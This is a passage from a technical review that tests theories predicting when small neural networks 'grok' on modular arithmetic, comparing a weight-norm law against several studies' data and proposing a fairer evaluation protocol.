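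The forecasts are too long, probably because the formula includes time after the network had generalised, when its weights were still shrinking. Starting from about 3,900, weight decay alone would reduce the squared norm to about 530 over 1,000 steps. The listed $V_{\text{post}}$ is about 300, so the norm must have kept falling after the network grokked.

### Where the norm gap disappears

At $\lambda=2$, three of ten networks grokked, on average at step 43,667. The squared norm was 599 at memorisation and 602 after grokking, so the law predicts no delay. Khanh and colleagues treat this setting as the edge of the law's range, where weight decay is too strong for the network to reach a memorised solution with a large norm.

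How strongly this counts against the law depends on when the three networks memorised their data, which the paper doesn't report. If they memorised early, they grokked after a very long delay without a norm gap, and the law is wrong for them. If they fitted the training data only around step 43,000, the two norms would be equal because the networks didn't grok. That wouldn't contradict the law, but the law still doesn't predict that generalisation would take 20 times as long as at $\lambda=1$.

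None of the networks with weak weight decay ($\lambda=0.01$) grokked within 15,000 steps, which the researchers attribute to the lack of a norm gap to drive the change. But the norm listed as "after grokking" for these networks must have been measured before any grokking. If they had to reach the same final norm as the networks with $\lambda=0.1$, the law would predict a delay of about 100,000 steps. The experiment probably stopped too early to show whether they grok.

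The paper also contains a theorem that, with weight decay, a delay can occur only if there is a norm gap, $V_{\text{mem}}>V_{\text{post}}$. The networks that grokked while their norm rose, or while a clamp held it constant, don't strictly contradict this theorem. Kumar and colleagues' networks had no weight decay, Notsawo and colleagues' used other penalties, and a clamp adds a rescaling step that the theorem doesn't cover.

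But the theorem's conclusion depends on the assumption that, after memorisation, weight decay is the only systematic force on the norm. Under that assumption the norm can only fall, so any later solution must have a smaller one. The last step of the proof excludes only a delay "under the norm-separation mechanism", which comes close to assuming the result. In the clamped networks, the gradients that the theorem neglects were enough to produce generalisation.

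*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* describes the two results as complementary, since the law covers weights that shrink freely and the clamp stops them from shrinking. This is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that grokking in general requires a norm gap. The effects also differ greatly in size. At standard settings, the law implies that a norm 10% larger at memorisation adds about 95 steps, whereas holding the norm 10% higher roughly doubled the grokking time.

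The law also correctly predicts a failure to grok on sparse parity. There the norm rose after memorisation, and all 15 networks fitted the training data and generalised at about the same time. This is consistent with the theorem, although researchers can only learn that the norm rose by finishing the run. The group's later paper reports grokking on sparse parity, so the task itself doesn't rule it out.

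### Does grokking need AdamW?

Khanh and colleagues also claim that grokking requires an optimiser that can separate memorising from shrinking the weights, as AdamW does. As evidence, they report that five networks trained by stochastic gradient descent with $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=1$ never memorised anything, and the networks' weights shrank almost to zero.

A simpler explanation for the failure is that the weight decay is too strong. Here it adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}V$ to the loss, so with $\lambda=1$ even the compact solution, at $V\approx300$, incurs a penalty of 150. Fitting the data lowers the cross-entropy by at most about $\ln97\approx4.6$ from random guessing. Weights near zero therefore give a much lower total loss, and gradient descent converges to them. AdamW rescales the gradient but not the decay, so the same $\lambda$ is far weaker relative to the training signal.

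Gradient descent does produce grokking at other settings. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained MLPs by full-batch gradient descent with momentum, a learning rate of 0.03 and a weight decay of 0.0005. All five networks grokked after an average delay of 45,600 steps. When they raised the weight decay to 0.002, none could memorise, the same failure Khanh and colleagues saw.

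### The law on someone else's networks

Manir and Rupa varied depth, architecture, activation function and weight decay, mostly on addition modulo 97 with 20% of the table used for training. They ran most experiments with three to five seeds per setting and used different optimisers for MLPs and transformers. Their results independently check several of the predictions above.

The predicted scaling with weight decay held well for the MLPs. Raising $\lambda$ tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, shortened the average delay from 220,000 to 25,333 steps, so the product of $\lambda$ and the delay changed by only about 15%. For transformers with AdamW, the scaling held between $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.5 but failed at higher values. Over three seeds, the average delays at $\lambda=0.5$, 1, 2 and 5 were 35,333, 44,000, 65,333 and 24,000 steps. These averages are noisy. Manir and Rupa used them to choose $\lambda=5$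 as the best setting, but with five seeds its average delay was 50,800 steps, the same as they had found for $\lambda=1$.

Even at fixed settings, the delay varied widely with the random seed. Of five two-layer MLPs that differed only in their seed, four had delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth didn't grok within 400,000 steps.

The effect of depth is harder to interpret. Five four-layer MLPs failed to grok, while most two-layer ones succeeded. Manir and Rupa suggest that the deeper networks got stuck in a memorised solution, but their table lists no memorisation time for these networks, and they later attribute the failure to weight decay that was too strong to allow memorisation. Wider four-layer networks with weaker decay and a higher learning rate all grokked. Eight-layer networks grokked in three of five cases, but they also had extra width, residual connections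 and LayerNorm, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of depth.

The activation function affected the timing. With $\lambda=0.0005$, the delay averaged 45,600 steps for networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and 196,800 steps for networks with ReLU. On modular multiplication, the delay was again about four times as long with ReLU. No formula in the table above includes the activation function, so the formulas could reflect its effect only through a measured norm or a fitted constant.

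Manir and Rupa conclude that the activation function controls how fast the weight norm reaches a common threshold for grokking, not the threshold itself. In a separate experiment with six configurations and one seed for each, they recorded the root-mean-square size of the weights when test accuracy passed 99%. It was about 0.022 for both GELU and ReLU, although the ReLU network took 6.9 times as long to get there. Part of that difference comes from weight decay, which was twice as strong in the GELU run they chose. At equal weight decay, the ReLU network took 3.3 times as long.

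The evidence for a common threshold is weak. The five networks of width 512 had similar weight sizes at grokking, while a smaller network's weights were three times as large. But when the networks are compared by total norm, one of the transformers stands out instead of the small network. Based on a rough count of the weights, the total norm at grokking was about 24 for the three larger MLPs, 30 for the small one, and 29 and 46 for the two transformers.

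The same experiment can be used to test the norm-separation law on networks that the law's developers didn't train. Manir and Rupa don't list the norm at memorisation, but they report that it fell rapidly from the start, so using the initial norm instead should, if anything, make the predicted delay too long. The prediction for the MLPs is based on the usual form of weight decay with momentum, which shrinks the weights at a rate of $\eta\lambda/(1-\beta)$, with $\beta=0.9$.

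| Network (width 512) | Initial norm ÷ norm at grokking | Predicted delay | Observed delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, GELU, $\lambda=0.0005$ | 8.9 | 14,500 | 54,000 |
| MLP, GELU, $\lambda=0.001$ | 9.3 | 7,400 | 26,000 |
| MLP, ReLU, $\lambda=0.0005$ | 9.5 | 15,000 | 180,000 |
| Transformer, $\lambda=1$ | 5.0 | 1,600 | 58,000 |
| Transformer, $\lambda=5$ | 7.5 | 400 | 12,000 |

The law predicts delays that are too short by a factor of 3.5 to 12 for the MLPs and 30 or more for the transformers. A better measurement of the norm at memorisation couldn't fix this, because the norm would have to fall by a factor of $e^{58}$ to account for a delay of 58,000 steps at $\eta\lambda=0.001$.

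In these networks, the norm fell to a low plateau, and grokking came near the bottom of the decline. The networks apparently spent most of the delay at a norm where weight decay and the training loss nearly balanced, so shrinking the weights took up only a small part of the delay. Khanh and colleagues trained on 50% of the table rather than 20%, and their networks grokked while the norm was still falling. The law probably works when there is enough data for a network to generalise during the initial fall, and fails when generalisation takes longer. The two sets of networks also differ in other ways, including width and LayerNorm, so this explanation needs its own experiment.

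### A forecast without a theory

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* that certain oscillations early in the training curve tend to precede grokking. They detect these oscillations by applying a Fourier transform to the curve and measuring the strength of its low-frequency components. The method is meant to let anyone searching for settings that lead to grokking drop the unpromising ones without training each network for a very long time.

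The method can be used without measuring the weight norm, knowing the general solution or explaining why networks grok, but it predicts only whether a network will grok, not when. It also relies on an association that may hold only for some optimisers, because Thilak and colleagues had linked oscillations before grokking to a "slingshot" effect of adaptive optimisers. Manir and Rupa suggest that the same effect is one reason why delays varied more in their transformers than in their MLPs.

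Still, it is a useful baseline, because a theory meant to predict whether a network will grok should do better than a purely empirical signal from the same early part of training. None of the theories in the table has been compared with such a signal.

### What carries over

The scaling with $1/(\eta\lambda)$ generalizes best across settings. It has appeared in MLPs and transformers, with and without momentum, on addition with several moduli, as long as weight decay is strong enough to act within the run but not so strong that it interferes with fitting. Someone who has already seen a network grok can probably use it to estimate how a moderate change in weight decay will affect the grokking time. It is less reliable for the learning rate, since in Khanh and colleagues' sweep the grokking time grew much faster than $1/\eta$.

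The delay multiplied by $\eta\lambda$ differs between studies. It was about 1 in Khanh and colleagues' transformers at standard settings, but about 44 in Manir and Rupa's, which used the same modulus, optimiser, learning rate and weight decay. A forecast calibrated on the first set would have underestimated the delay in the second by a factor of more than 40.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Multiplication took much longer than addition in Khanh and colleagues' experiments but slightly less time in Manir and Rupa's. There is almost no evidence for larger models. The transformers in these two studies had at most a few million weights, and Khanh and colleagues leave open whether delays of this kind occur in language or image models. A forecast for such a model would also need some way to identify the general solution, or its norm, before the model finds it.

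### A fair test

A convincing forecast would have to meet stricter conditions than any of these theories has met. The forecasters would first calibrate their formula on a stated set of runs, for example addition modulo 59 and 97 with AdamW, and publish every constant, including a rule for estimating $V_{\text{post}}$ if the formula uses that quantity. They would then predict the results of runs they had not used for calibration. These should include new moduli and training fractions, another task such as permutations, gradient descent with momentum, and some settings where networks fail to grok.

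Each forecast should be made at a fixed point in training, such as 100 steps after memorisation, using only data recorded by then. Two networks with identical settings can differ tenfold in their delay, so the forecast should give the probability that the network groks within the training budget and a range for the step at which it does. An 80% range should contain the true step in about 80% of the runs that grok.

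The prediction error should be a ratio, because an error of 10,000 steps matters much more when the delay is 1,000 steps than when it is 200,000. Runs that don't grok within the training budget must also count in the score. Averaging only over successful seeds leaves them out, which makes a method look better where it is least reliable.

The forecast should also be more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicts the average delay from the calibration runs and one that predicts a constant divided by $\eta\lambda$. On the published data, the norm-separation law isn't clearly more accurate than either. The same test could be applied to the effective theory on small addition tasks without a modulus, but only with a separate estimate of the memorisation time.
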